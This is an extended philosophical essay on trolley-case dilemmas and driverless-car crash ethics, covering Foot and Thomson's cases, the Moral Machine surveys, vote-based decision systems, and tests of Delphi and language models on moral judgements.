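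## What trolley cases were designed to test, and how far car crashes resemble them

According to *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (LaCroix, 2022), researchers most often use moral dilemmas to test whether a machine behaves ethically. For driverless cars, they usually model the dilemma on a trolley case, in which an agent can save several people only by an act that kills someone else. Philosophers invented these cases to test moral principles, and assumed that the person in the story was a moral agent.

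### The tram driver and the judge

The first trolley case appeared in Foot's (1967) *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, which examined a principle that Catholics used in the abortion debate. The doctrine of double effect holds that it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm one foresees but does not intend, even where it would be wrong to intend the same harm as an end or as a means. To test whether this distinction matters in itself, Foot compared two cases with the same death toll that seem to call for different verdicts.

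In one of Foot's cases, the driver of a runaway tram can only choose between two narrow tracks. Five workmen are on the first and one is on the second, and anyone on the track he chooses will die. In another, a mob holds five hostages and demands a culprit for a crime. The judge doesn't know who committed it and can prevent the bloodshed only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Foot thought we would say without hesitation that the driver should steer towards the one man, yet most of us would be appalled if the judge framed somebody.

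One explanation, from the doctrine of double effect, is that the judge needs his victim to die, while the driver does not need the man on the track to die. Foot remarked that if the man managed to cling to the side of the tunnel, the driver would not leap off and "brain him with a crowbar". If the judge's victim proved hard to hang, the judge would have to kill him some other way.

Foot came to prefer a different explanation, based on the difference between negative duties, such as not injuring people, and positive duties, such as helping them. The driver will injure somebody whatever he does, so he should injure as few people as he can. The judge would injure one man to help five others, and our duty not to injure is generally stricter than our duty to help.

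The two explanations give different answers in another of her cases. A hospital could save five patients by making a gas, but this would release lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient whom the staff cannot move. Nobody would intend the sixth patient's death, so double effect seems to allow making the gas. Foot's distinction counts against it, because the hospital would be injuring one person to help others. Most people would probably agree with Foot's distinction here.

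This method explains why the cases are so artificial. Foot knew that in real life the man on the track would hardly ever be certain to die. She left out that uncertainty because people might otherwise view the driver's and the judge's choices differently just because one death was more likely than the other.

### The bystander and the footbridge

Judith Jarvis Thomson named the puzzle in *Killing, Letting Die, and the Trolley Problem* (1976). Her later article, *The Trolley Problem* (1985), raised a difficulty for Foot. The trolley's brakes have failed and its driver has fainted, but a bystander can throw a switch to send it towards one workman instead of five. A driver who did nothing would kill the five by driving into them, while a bystander who did nothing would only let them die. If killing one person is worse than letting five die, the bystander must leave the switch alone, but Thomson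 thought he may throw it.

In the footbridge case, you are standing on a bridge above the track instead of beside a switch. Next to you is a very fat man whose body would stop the trolley if you pushed him over the railing. Everybody Thomson asked said that pushing him would be wrong, although this too would save five people and kill one.

The trolley problem, as most people now understand it, is to explain why diverting the trolley seems permissible and pushing the man does not. In the essay collection *The Trolley Problem*, Lillehammer stresses that the problem arises only when we compare two cases. The second case can vary. Thomson mainly contrasted the bystander with a surgeon who could cut up one healthy visitor and use his organs to save five patients.

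In her own 1985 solution, the bystander makes something that already threatens five people threaten one instead, and does so by turning a trolley, which does not in itself infringe anybody's rights. Toppling a man off a bridge infringes his rights, even if he lands unhurt.

She also considered the simpler idea that the bystander, unlike the surgeon, does not *use* anyone. To test it, she imagined that the side track loops back towards the five, so that the trolley would still reach them if the one large workman's body did not stop it. The bystander now needs the workman there, just as the surgeon needs the healthy visitor. Thomson doubted that an extra bit of track could make a major moral difference, so she concluded that using someone could not be the explanation.

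Philosophers disagree even about the bystander case, the half of the puzzle that most people find easy. Thomson changed her mind about it in 2008. As Shaver (2011) explains in *Thomson's Trolley Switch*, she argued that if I would not turn the trolley onto myself to save the five, I cannot decently turn it onto somebody else. Shaver replies that Thomson confuses a person's character with what that person is permitted to do. Someone might be too selfish to accept a blackened toenail to save five lives, but if the only way to save them were to blacken a stranger's toenail, she ought to do it.

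### How crash dilemmas differ

Nyholm and Smids (2016), in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*, describe a crash that closely resembles a trolley case. A heavy truck leaves its lane and heads for a self-driving car carrying five passengers. The car can save them by swerving onto the pavement, where it would kill an elderly pedestrian. Nyholm and Smids argue that the resemblance is misleading in three ways.

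The person at the switch decides alone and on the spot, and knows only a few facts. Engineers, lawyers, manufacturers and ordinary citizens can have a say in how a car should behave long before any crash, and they can consider whatever they think is relevant. Nyholm and Smids conclude that these people make the morally important decisions and the car merely carries them out, which would make a crash dilemma mainly a test of the planners.

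Trolley cases also stipulate what will happen. A real car could only estimate the truck's weight, and could not predict with certainty whether the truck driver would brake or the pedestrian would jump out of the way. This uncertainty can change what we think the car should do. Many people who would object to killing the pedestrian for certain might accept a 1% risk of killing him to save five passengers.

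The remaining difference is that trolley cases set aside questions of responsibility. Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, notes that students often ask whether they would go to jail for pushing the man off the footbridge, and that teachers usually tell them to ignore the question. That question can't be ignored after a real crash. Drawing on the philosophers Antti Kauppinen and Frances Kamm, Nyholm adds that the people at risk in a trolley case are equally innocent, but in traffic one of them may have caused the danger by driving recklessly, and it may be fair for that person to bear more of the risk.

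### Whether the comparison is still useful

Basl and Behrends, in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, reply that a thought experiment can include risk and liability. We could ask whether someone should pull a switch that has an 80% chance of diverting the trolley, or whether she should pull it knowing what penalty the law will impose. They are right that the differences do not rule out thought experiments. But Foot could tell which feature was affecting her verdict because she had removed most of the others. If a case includes a probability, a penalty and a reckless driver, it is much harder to tell what we are reacting to.

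The philosopher Geoff Keeling defends the simple cases as idealisations, like the ideal gas law, which helps us understand gases although it does not exactly describe any real gas. Nyholm thinks the comparison with trolley cases is worth making as one method among several, partly because working out where it fails shows what matters in real crashes.

Basl and Behrends object to copying trolley verdicts into cars for a different reason. They imagine two programmers who both want to save as many lives as possible. The first wants half of the car's training examples to be unavoidable crashes. The second answers that such crashes are rare, and that training heavily for them could make the car worse at ordinary driving and get it into more accidents. If the second programmer is right, the best way to save lives overall might be to build a car that, in a few unusual crashes, hits five people instead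 of one. An observer who saw only one of those crashes might wrongly conclude that the car's designers did not care how many people it hit.

This example also complicates the claim that a car merely implements its planners' decisions. If the programmers leave crash dilemmas out of the training, the car will still do something when one occurs, but nobody will have decided what. That doesn't mean the car decided in any morally interesting sense, since a ball rolling down a hill also ends up somewhere nobody chose.

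We also have reason to distrust the verdicts themselves. After more than fifty years, philosophers have not agreed on a principle that explains our reactions to trolley cases. The psychologist Joshua Greene found that most people think it is wrong to push the man off the footbridge but permissible to drop him through a trapdoor by throwing a switch. It is hard to believe this difference matters morally. The philosopher Shelley Kagan suspects that any principle that matched all our reactions would rely on many distinctions we would reject as irrelevant.

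If Kagan is right, we can learn something about method from trolley cases, but not a rule for cars. Crash dilemmas are similar enough that we should distrust our immediate reactions to them too. We would do better to start from more general judgements, such as that it is worse to kill more people than fewer, or that people in cars should not shift their risks onto pedestrians. More realistic cases might produce more reliable reactions, but they also involve probabilities, which people tend to handle badly. General judgements don't settle every case either. The two above conflict when a car can save its five passengers by hitting one pedestrian, and somebody then has to judge that case.

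The trapdoor result complicates the testing of machines. A machine that matched human verdicts perfectly would also judge the trapdoor and the push differently, and this difference would hardly be evidence that it understood morality.

### What a machine's verdict can show

An even simpler machine can give all the approved answers. Suppose a manufacturer describes crashes by four facts: how many people are in the car's path (one to five), how many are in the only other path (one to five), and whether each group is there legally. This gives 5 × 5 × 2 × 2 = 100 possible crashes. A panel of ethicists discusses each one and writes "stay" or "swerve" beside it. The car stores the list, and when a crash is unavoidable, it finds the matching row and follows its instruction.

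The car will get full marks on any test that uses these 100 crashes and scores only the verdict. But it understands nothing about them, including why five deaths are worse than one. If the panel had swapped "stay" and "swerve" throughout, the car would follow the verdicts just as reliably, even though more people would die. The panel did all the moral thinking, but an examiner who saw only the verdicts could not tell the car from a thoughtful person who agreed with the panel.

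There may be too many kinds of crash for any real machine to work like this. Adding just 30 more yes-or-no facts would expand the table to about 107 billion rows. If a machine gave the approved verdict in all of those cases but could store only a tiny fraction of them, it must have found some pattern, which would be evidence against pure memorisation. But the pattern could be very shallow, such as "hit the smaller group". That rule could agree with the panel in the great majority of rows, and a machine would only need to count to follow it.

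The table responds to reasons, up to a point. Its verdict may change if there is one person ahead instead of five, and the number of people at risk is a good reason for it to change. But the table can respond only to facts that the panel thought to list. Thomson mentions the possibility that the five people on the track are Mafia members dressed as workmen, who have tied the one workman to the other track, hoping you will run him over. Most adults would see at once that this matters, but the table has no entry for it.

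A machine's verdicts are equally poor evidence that it lacks moral understanding. Thomson gave opposite answers about the bystander in 1985 and 2008, and she was a moral agent both times. When a machine disagrees with most people about the switch, either may have missed something.

LaCroix makes the related argument that moral dilemmas are unsuitable as benchmarks because they are designed to have no right answer. A benchmark is a set of examples and a way of scoring performance on them. In image recognition, a program scores a point when it labels a picture of a dog as a dog. With no right answer to score against, researchers who use the Moral Machine, an online survey about how driverless cars should crash, can measure only how closely a program agrees with the average respondent. LaCroix calls it a category mistake to treat this agreement as a measure of how ethical the program is.

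Someone who doubts that moral facts exist could reply that social acceptance is the best standard available. LaCroix more or less grants this, but objects that researchers often present the score as something else. A company could also mislead the public by advertising a car as "ethical" because it did well on a set of trolley cases.

The claim that dilemmas have no right answer is too strong for some of the original cases. Foot chose the tram driver because she thought the verdict was clear, and Thomson said the same about the footbridge. They found it difficult to explain both verdicts at once. A benchmark could therefore include cases on which nearly everyone agrees after careful thought, and a machine that regularly got these wrong would be dangerous. LaCroix's argument is much stronger for cases such as the truck and the elderly pedestrian, where thoughtful people disagree. Even a benchmark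 made entirely of clear cases would measure only moral performance, since the table could pass it.

### More informative tests

Asking for explanations, as James Moor recommended, would improve the test, but the panel could add a persuasive explanation to every row of the table. An explanation is more informative if we can use it to predict what the machine will do next. If a machine's reason for turning the trolley is that fewer people would die, its answer should change when there are five people on the side track and one ahead, but not when the workmen wear different jackets. An examiner can also choose follow-up questions after hearing the explanation, which makes the answers harder to prepare in advance. Explanations should not be the only test, however, because Huckleberry Finn would have failed it even though he was right to help Jim escape.

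Engineers can learn something by changing the facts of a case even if the machine cannot speak. Foot's remark about the crowbar suggests a test for cars. In a simulation, a car swerves away from five people and towards one, who then jumps clear. If the car drives past him, hitting him would have been only a side effect of avoiding the five. If it turns to follow him, its software is treating the collision as a goal. Engineers would then know what the car is aiming at, but not whether it understands why that aim is good or bad. To test for understanding, they would need to add facts that the designers had not anticipated, some morally relevant and some not, and see whether the machine could tell which were which.

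Trolley cases also come with the options, the number of victims and the moral question already stated, so whoever is answering doesn't have to notice that there is a moral question. In Semler's account, noticing that an injury matters is one of the abilities that make an agent responsive to moral reasons. A better test might ask an AI system to find the fastest route for a delivery van, without mentioning safety, and supply a map on which that route passes a primary school just as the children are leaving. A system that pointed out the danger would have done something that no trolley case requires. One such answer would not prove much, because the system might have learned to mention children whenever it comes across a school. The examiner would need many different situations, including some where the danger is less familiar.

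Sometimes the best response to a dilemma is to question it. Nyholm describes how the novelist Dorothy Allison refused to choose whether to send a single lifeboat to five people or to one, and instead asked why nobody had provided more. This would miss the point as a reply to Foot, who needed a forced choice to test a principle. But Allison had noticed that somebody was responsible for the shortage, and her answer would be counted as wrong on a test that accepted only "five" or "one".

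## Surveys of how people want cars to choose between victims

Foot and Thomson tested moral principles mainly against their own verdicts and those of people they knew. By 2015, psychologists and computer scientists were asking many more people what a driverless car should do when it cannot avoid killing someone. The answers are evidence of what the public would accept. Some researchers have also treated them as a guide to what cars ought to do, and one group used them to train a machine.

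### Approving of a car and buying it

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, ran six online surveys of US residents, paying each participant 25 cents. In the first, 76% of 182 participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the second, of 451 people, the average approval rate for the sacrifice was 23% if it would save one pedestrian, and rose with the number of pedestrians saved.

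The third survey asked 259 people to imagine that they were in the car with somebody else, such as a family member. They still tended to rate the sacrifice as moral, but their median likelihood of buying a car that would make it was 19 on a scale of 1 to 100, compared with 50 for a car that would protect its passengers even if it had to kill 10 or 20 pedestrians. In the fourth survey, 267 people divided 100 points between different types of software. A car that would kill its passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points for how moral it was and 50 as a car for other people to have, but only 33 as a car they would buy themselves.

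Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, because everyone is tempted to ride in a car that protects its passengers while hoping that other people's cars will sacrifice theirs. Governments often solve such problems by making the better behaviour compulsory. In the fifth survey, however, average support for a legal requirement was below the midpoint of the scale in every scenario. In the sixth, the median likelihood of buying a car was 59 without such regulation and 21 with it.

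A law requiring driverless cars to sacrifice their passengers to save more people could lead to more deaths if it put off buyers. Suppose driverless cars would prevent 1,000 deaths a year in a country, and self-sacrificing software would prevent another five. If the law delayed these benefits by one year, the software would take 200 years to make up for the delay. But the evidence that buyers would stay away is weak, because survey participants were guessing about a product not yet on sale. Bonnefon and colleagues accept that attitudes may change. People who hail a driverless taxi also do not choose its software, and may never think about it.

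Some participants approved of a sacrifice they would not make themselves, which is roughly what Thomson criticised in 2008. If Shaver's reply to her is right, their reluctance to buy the car is evidence about their courage, not about what the car should do. So we shouldn't treat what people would buy as a measure of what they think is right.

### The Moral Machine

These surveys varied only a few features of a crash, while the Moral Machine, a website that went online in June 2016, varied many at once. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, analysed 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

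A visitor to the site sees a car whose brakes have failed. The car will kill one group if it stays on course and another if it swerves. Each group has one to five members, drawn from 20 types of character, including a baby, a pregnant woman, a doctor, a criminal and a dog. The visitor clicks on the outcome they prefer. Each session has 13 such accidents.

The accidents vary nine factors. Six describe the victims: species (human or pet), number, age, gender, fitness and social status. The other three are whether the car must swerve to spare them, whether they are passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. Each session has thirteen accidents. One is completely random, and the other twelve test each of the first six factors twice, while the site varies the remaining three at random. Researchers have since put similar dilemmas to language models, as in *Scaling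 Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026).

Awad and colleagues measured how much each factor mattered by calculating its average marginal component effect. For age, this is the probability that respondents spare the young characters minus the probability that they spare the elderly ones, averaged over the other factors. It would be 0 if age made no difference and 1 if everybody always spared the young.

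The effect for age was 0.49, which is the probability of sparing the young minus the probability of sparing the elderly. When one group is young and the other elderly, the respondent spares exactly one of them, so the two probabilities add up to 1. If *p* is the probability of sparing the young, then *p* − (1 − *p*) = 0.49, and *p* = 0.745. Respondents therefore spared the young about three times out of four.

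The number is also an average over people. It would be about three-quarters if everyone spared the young in about three-quarters of their decisions, but also if 49% of people always spared the young and the other 51% ignored age. Those who ignored age would still spare the young half the time by chance, which adds 25.5% to the 49%. In that case, most respondents would have given age no weight.

The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the elderly. The preference for the young conflicts with Germany's official ethics rules, which forbid distinctions by age. Respondents also tended to spare pedestrians who were crossing legally and people of higher status, and had weaker preferences for sparing women and the physically fit. The preferences for sparing pedestrians over passengers and for keeping the car on course were so weak that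 Awad and colleagues doubted their relevance to policy.

Nearly 493,000 respondents also answered questions about themselves. Their age, education, gender, income, politics and religion made little difference to their choices, and none reversed a preference. For example, both men and women tended to spare women, but women did so more.

Differences between countries were larger. Awad and colleagues compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and found three clusters:

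- The *Western* cluster contains North America and many European countries.
- The *Eastern* cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. Its preferences for the young and for people of higher status were much weaker than elsewhere.
- The *Southern* cluster consists of Latin America together with France and some territories with French influence. It had a weaker preference for humans over pets and stronger ones for women, the young, the fit and people of higher status.

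Most of these are differences of degree. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) lists scores from the Moral Machine's website that run from 0 for the weakest preference among 117 countries to 1 for the strongest. For sparing more lives, the United States scores 0.68, Mexico 0.53, China 0.21 and Japan 0.00. Japan's preference for saving more people was therefore the weakest in the ranking, but its score does not mean that people there were indifferent to how many died.

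Some of the variation follows social conditions. Respondents in countries with greater economic inequality more strongly preferred to save high-status characters. A country's distribution of income doesn't seem to make an executive's life more worth saving than a homeless person's, so this preference probably reflects what people are used to. Respondents in poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally. That might be more reasonable, since crossing illegally is less wrong where nearly everyone has to do it.

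Awad and colleagues warn that their respondents chose to take part and may not represent their countries. Respondents also learn from the site exactly who the victims are and that they will certainly die, which no car could know.

### The option to treat people equally

The Moral Machine gives respondents no way to say that gender should make no difference. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested how much this matters with 1,174 people in the United States and 1,178 in the United Kingdom. They randomly assigned some participants to choose between, for example, a car that kills men to save women and one that does the opposite. The others could also choose to treat the lives of men and women equally.

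When people had to choose between saving men and women, 87.7% saved women, but 97.9% chose equal treatment when that was an option. About 80% also wanted cars to treat children and elderly people equally. Equal treatment was the most common answer to every question except whether to save more people or fewer.

These results do not contradict each other. A person may think that gender should never decide who lives, but if she must choose between two groups that differ only in gender, a slight inclination is enough to decide her answer. Bigman and Gray ask what would happen if the Moral Machine made people choose between black and white victims. The totals might well show a racial bias, but that would not mean anybody wanted racist cars on the road.

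Two follow-up studies tested the finding. In one, with 843 Americans, the third option described a car that decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering the feature in question. For gender, 92.6% still chose this option, as did 88.8% for fitness and 84.7% for status. But 53.1% wanted the car to spare people who obeyed the law over people who broke it. In the other study, 993 Americans chose between two cars. One considered only structural features of the crash, such as the number of people and whether the car had to swerve. The other also considered personal features such as age, gender and status. Of the participants, 89.9% chose the first car.

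In a reply published alongside Bigman and Gray's article, the Moral Machine team objected to the wording of the main study, because the first two options mentioned killing and the third did not. The third could have been described just as accurately, and much less attractively, as "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". They noted that the less flattering wording in the follow-up study reduced support for equal treatment by at least 16 percentage points on half the questions. The follow-up also used a different sample, so wording may not explain the whole drop. Large majorities still wanted cars to ignore gender, fitness and status.

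The team also had unpublished data from the Moral Machine. After their thirteen decisions, users could adjust nine sliders, one for each factor. The age slider had a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other, and a user who wanted equal treatment could leave it in the middle. As a group, the 585,531 users who moved at least one slider clearly favored humans, more lives, the young and people crossing legally. For gender, fitness, swerving, and passengers versus pedestrians, the most common position was the middle.

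Users' slider answers clearly differed from their earlier choices only on social status. Users had tended to save high-status characters in the accidents, but when they stated a preference directly, the most common answer was to treat everyone equally. The team concluded that the earlier choices may have revealed an implicit bias that users would not want cars to act on.

Each slider started at a position that the site had estimated from the user's choices, which may have influenced where people left it. The team also reported results for only the sliders that users had moved, but the starting position can affect those too. This makes the result for status more impressive, because users moved away from the preference that the site suggested.

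The two groups of researchers therefore agree on more than their exchange suggests. Both found that people want cars to save more lives and do not want them to consider gender or status. They disagree about age, but the wording, the starting positions and the samples could all have affected those answers. A government could not learn from these studies whether the public wants cars to favour children.

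Tolmeijer, Arpatzoglou and colleagues (2023), in *Trolleys, crashes, and perception*, added a different third option, "no preference", because a survey that forces people to choose can record preferences they do not have. Someone with no preference may have no view about a particular crash, whereas choosing equal treatment expresses a definite view about what the car should ignore.

### Whether a car may shift its risks onto others

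The philosopher John Harris thinks the Moral Machine should never have included some of its questions. In *The Immoral Machine*, Harris (2020) accuses the experiment of making reckless assumptions about morality, the law and what driverless cars can decide. In a talk, *The moral status of so-called moral machines*, he discusses one of the experiment's scenarios, in which a car with three passengers will hit a concrete barrier unless it runs over three old people who are crossing against the signal.

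Harris thinks a human driver would obviously have to hit the barrier and trust the airbags and crumple zones, since drivers have no right to kill innocent people to avoid a risk to themselves. He thinks the pedestrians don't deserve to die even if they are jaywalking. He proposes that driverless cars should always risk themselves and their occupants before they endanger bystanders. He admits that few people would want to ride in such a car, as Bonnefon and colleagues found, and says this may be for the best.

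Part of Harris's argument depends on changing the Moral Machine's scenario, in which the passengers are certain to die. He points out that in a real crash they would probably be safer than the people on the crossing. He is right, and this is a good reason not to turn the survey's weak preference for pedestrians into a rule for cars. If the passengers were certain to die, he would have to rely entirely on the claim about drivers' rights.

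That claim is also harder to apply when nobody is driving. A child in the back of a driverless taxi is as innocent as a pedestrian and has no more control over the car. Passengers arguably should bear the journey's risks because they benefit from it, but this is a weaker reason than the one that applies to a driver who would be saving herself. Harris's rule also does not help when the car is empty and must hit one pedestrian or another. But it resolves many other cases without anyone having to compare the victims' ages or jobs.

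### A machine taught by votes

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used the Moral Machine's data to train a program that chooses between victims. They argued that a machine can make ethical decisions even if philosophers never agree on the right principles, because it can combine people's opinions instead. Their system has four steps:

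1. *Collecting votes.* The data contain 18,254,285 choices between two outcomes by 1,303,778 people, or about 14 choices each.
2. *Learning each voter's preferences.* The program describes an outcome by 23 numbers, such as how many people are involved and how many of them are elderly women. It then finds a weight for each number, so that the outcomes a voter chose tend to score higher than those the voter rejected.
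3. *Averaging.* The program averages the weights of all 1.3 million voters.
4. *Choosing.* In a crash, the car uses the average weights to score each possible outcome and picks the one with the highest score.

A voter with weights *β* gives an outcome *x* the score *β*·*x*, which is the sum of its features, each multiplied by its weight. The model assumes that the voter will prefer *x* to another outcome *z* with probability Φ(*β*·(*x* − *z*)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The probability is 0.5 when the two scores are equal and approaches 1 as the score of *x* rises further above that of *z*.

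Averaging people's weights can give a different result from a majority vote. Suppose Anna and Amir each subtract 2 points for every pedestrian killed and 1 for every passenger, while Ben subtracts 1 for a pedestrian and 4 for a passenger. A car must kill either two pedestrians or three passengers. Anna and Amir score killing the pedestrians at −4 and killing the passengers at −3, so they would spare the pedestrians. Ben scores the same outcomes at −2 and −12, so he would spare the passengers. With the average weights, killing the pedestrians scores about −3.3 and killing the passengers scores −6. The car would kill the pedestrians, against the preference of two of the three voters, because Ben subtracts so much for each passenger.

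Noothigattu and colleagues tested how often their shortcut, averaging the individual models, gives the same result as a vote among them. Over 3,000 test cases, the two agreed 98.2% of the time when there were two possible outcomes and 95.1% when there were ten. This agreement doesn't show that the result is morally right or that the models describe the voters correctly. In a separate test with invented voters, models that had learned from 30 choices per voter, compared with about 14 per real voter, picked the correct winner 84.3% of the time.

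The system was a proof of concept, and its designers meant it only for dilemmas that the car cannot avoid and the law does not settle. They acknowledged that many users may not have thought carefully about their answers, and they questioned whether gender and profession should count at all.

Averaging people's preferences can also be unfair to minorities. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, model a population of two groups, each with uniform preferences. If the smaller group is a quarter of the population and the groups disagree about half of all possible pairs of outcomes, their formula implies that the minority gets its way in about 20% of the disputes. If they disagree about five pairs in six, it gets its way in only about 9%. That is still better for the minority than a simple majority vote on each case, which would give it nothing. But Feffer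 and colleagues also show that this advantage can disappear if people misreport their preferences to influence the average. Whenever the two groups settle into stable strategies, the majority wins every dispute.

Someone also has to decide who the voters are. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* gives each respondent equal standing, whereas *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) uses Moral Machine data to model 137 countries as one voter each, so a small country counts for as much as a large one. Collecting more responses could not settle which arrangement is fairer.

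### From votes to right action

Harris compares the Moral Machine to settling the shape of the earth by asking people what shape they would prefer. This is too harsh on Awad and colleagues, who say that public preferences should not necessarily be the main basis for policy. But they also hope for machines that "unerringly follow these moral preferences", and the voting system was an attempt to build such a machine.

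Some argue that votes can be evidence of what is right. Noothigattu and colleagues cite a suggestion by the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer and others that a system combining many people's moral views might be better than any individual, because personal mistakes would cancel out. This is plausible for mistakes that point in different directions, such as those made by tired respondents who click on the wrong group or misread the picture, but not for a mistake that most people share. If most respondents are slightly biased towards people of high status, surveying another million of them will measure that bias more precisely without reducing it.

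A community might also be entitled to settle a question by voting even if the vote does not reveal the right answer. Towns set speed limits this way, and the people who bear the risks of driverless cars surely deserve a say in how they behave. Harris's best reply is that a click on a website is a poor way to have a say. Jurors must listen to both sides and discuss the evidence before deciding whether someone goes to prison, and nobody asked the Moral Machine's users to do anything similar. Awad and colleagues hoped the experiment would encourage governments to hold proper public consultations.

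These survey results don't directly show whether a car can be a moral agent. Moral Machine respondents judged what the car should do, and a person can do that without thinking that the car would deserve blame for doing something else. In *Goodness behind a wheel*, Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026) study what people expect of automated vehicles in ordinary traffic and deny, without contradiction, that the vehicles are moral agents in the human sense.

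The voting system is more relevant, because it is a real machine with a trained moral disposition. Harris would say that it selects without deciding, as a coin toss does. Unlike a coin toss, though, the system's choice depends on facts that matter morally, such as how many people would die. It also depends on whether the victims are executives or homeless people, if the voters' choices did. When Moral Machine users reached the sliders, many rejected the preference for high status that their own choices had implied. The voting system learned only from the choices and has no way to assess whether status is a good reason to save someone, so an engineer would have to notice the problem and remove the weight on status.

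## Experiments on the moral judgements of language models

A program trained on the Moral Machine's votes can judge only crashes, and only by the features its designers listed. Researchers can ask a language model about almost any situation, including white lies and medical treatment, and can change one detail of the question at a time. Most experiments have measured how often a model's verdicts agree with people's. Some newer ones test which details the verdicts depend on, and these bear more directly on moral agency.

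### Delphi

Delphi, from 2021, is the best-known system trained directly on moral judgements. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, who describe it in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025), started with a Google language model that had 11 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and extra training on common-sense questions. That training was relevant because judging whether a child may touch a socket with a coin, for example, requires knowing something about electricity. They then trained the model on the Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million judgements about everyday situations, mostly from educated white crowdworkers in the United States.

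A user types in a situation and Delphi returns a short verdict. It returns "wrong" for killing a bear, "okay" for killing a bear to save a child, and "wrong" for killing a bear to please a child. On situations held back from training, Delphi's verdicts matched the crowdworkers' 92.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3, a general-purpose model from 2020, and 79.5% for GPT-4, from 2023. The comparison favours Delphi because the test situations came from the same collection as its training data.

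Jiang and colleagues also wrote 259 new situations by adding context to simple actions. Whenever the context made people judge an action more or less favourably, Delphi's verdict moved in the same direction, and the size of the change matched people's judgements 74.5% of the time. Delphi had therefore learned something general about which circumstances make an action better or worse.

Delphi also made mistakes that hardly any adult would make. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi called it okay to spend $15,000 or $15 million on Christmas presents for one's own children, but wasteful to spend $15 billion. Visitors to the website soon got Delphi to produce racist, sexist and pro-genocidal verdicts, and within days the site had a disclaimer. Jiang and colleagues give "performing genocide if it creates jobs" as the sort of query that Delphi could get wrong, and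 note that the Norm Bank contained few such trade-offs. Delphi had plenty of examples in which a good purpose improves an action, but apparently too few in which the purpose makes no difference.

To measure Delphi's biases, the team combined 38 human rights with 213 groups of people into 8,094 statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi's answers disagreed with 1.3% of the statements overall, but with about 6% of those about groups defined by wealth or class. When the researchers changed "have" to "should have", the overall figure fell to 0.2%. Some of the original errors may therefore have been descriptions of an unjust world rather than endorsements of it. That doesn't excuse the remaining errors, which mainly concerned groups such as homeless people and North Koreans.

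The team tried two repairs. Collecting extra judgements on questions that Delphi had got wrong reduced the 1.3% to 0.7%. They also built a hybrid system that breaks a situation into parts, collects Delphi's verdicts on them, adds verdicts from written rules such as "do not kill", and looks for the overall verdict that best fits them all. Given "mass genocide for greater good", it rates the greater good as positive, but the verdicts on killing outweigh this. The hybrid did 3.7 percentage points better than Delphi on provocative questions and 2 points worse on ordinary ones.

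Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, think no gain in accuracy could justify training machines to make moral judgements from text. They contrast this with a contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox and the average guess was nearly right. Averaging worked because the ox had a weight that somebody could check, but moral questions have no such check, and most people in a society may share a prejudice. Their example is discrimination against Roma people, which majorities in parts of Europe accept.

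Delphi's training adjusts the model to give the highest possible probability to the judgements people gave, which is not strictly the same as averaging them. Suppose 60 of 100 workers call an action wrong and 40 call it acceptable. The model fits these answers best if it gives "wrong" a probability of 0.6 and "acceptable" a probability of 0.4. If it then returns the more probable verdict, it will always answer "wrong", and users will not learn that 40% of the workers disagreed. This strengthens the objection, because an average would have reflected the minority's view.

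Jiang and colleagues accept that Delphi picks up shared prejudices. They describe it as a model of what certain Americans think and do not endorse its verdicts. Talat and colleagues reply that "it's wrong" is a moral judgement whatever Delphi's makers intend, and that people develop their ethics by arguing, which nobody can do with Delphi. The critics are right that users will take its verdicts as advice. But if we accept the makers' description, Delphi is roughly like the psychopaths Véliz described, who can report what other people think is wrong without having a view of their own. A system trained only to predict other people's verdicts is a poor candidate for moral agency, however accurate its predictions are.

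Talat and colleagues would prefer engineers to build in safety features, as they do with seat belts, and leave moral reasoning to humans. This is sensible for a machine with a narrow job but less practical for an AI agent that handles somebody's correspondence and money, because its designers cannot foresee every situation that will raise a moral question.

### Crash dilemmas for language models

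In *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2023) described the Moral Machine's crashes in text and asked four models to choose between the outcomes. The models were GPT-3.5, from 2022, and GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2, from 2023. Like most people, they generally chose to save humans over pets and more lives over fewer, though PaLM 2 and Llama 2 departed from human preferences in other ways. The models also tended to be more uncompromising than people. For instance, human respondents spared the young over the elderly about three times out of four, an effect of 0.49. A model with an effect of 0.9 would have the same preference but spare the young 95% of the time.

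This comparison is slightly unfair to the models, because it compares a single system with an average of millions of people, many of whom may be just as uncompromising. Installing the model in every car would still be a bad idea, because it would eliminate the disagreement among human drivers and nearly always sacrifice the elderly.

A follow-up study, Ahmad and Takemoto's *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2024), covered 52 models from 2024 or earlier, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama and Gemma. It measured how far each model was from human preferences across the nine factors. If *m*₁ to *m*₉ are the model's effects and *h*₁ to *h*₉ are the human ones, the distance is

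√[(*m*₁ − *h*₁)² + (*m*₂ − *h*₂)² + … + (*m*₉ − *h*₉)²].

A model that matched people on seven factors but differed by 0.3 on age and 0.4 on status would have a distance of √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5.

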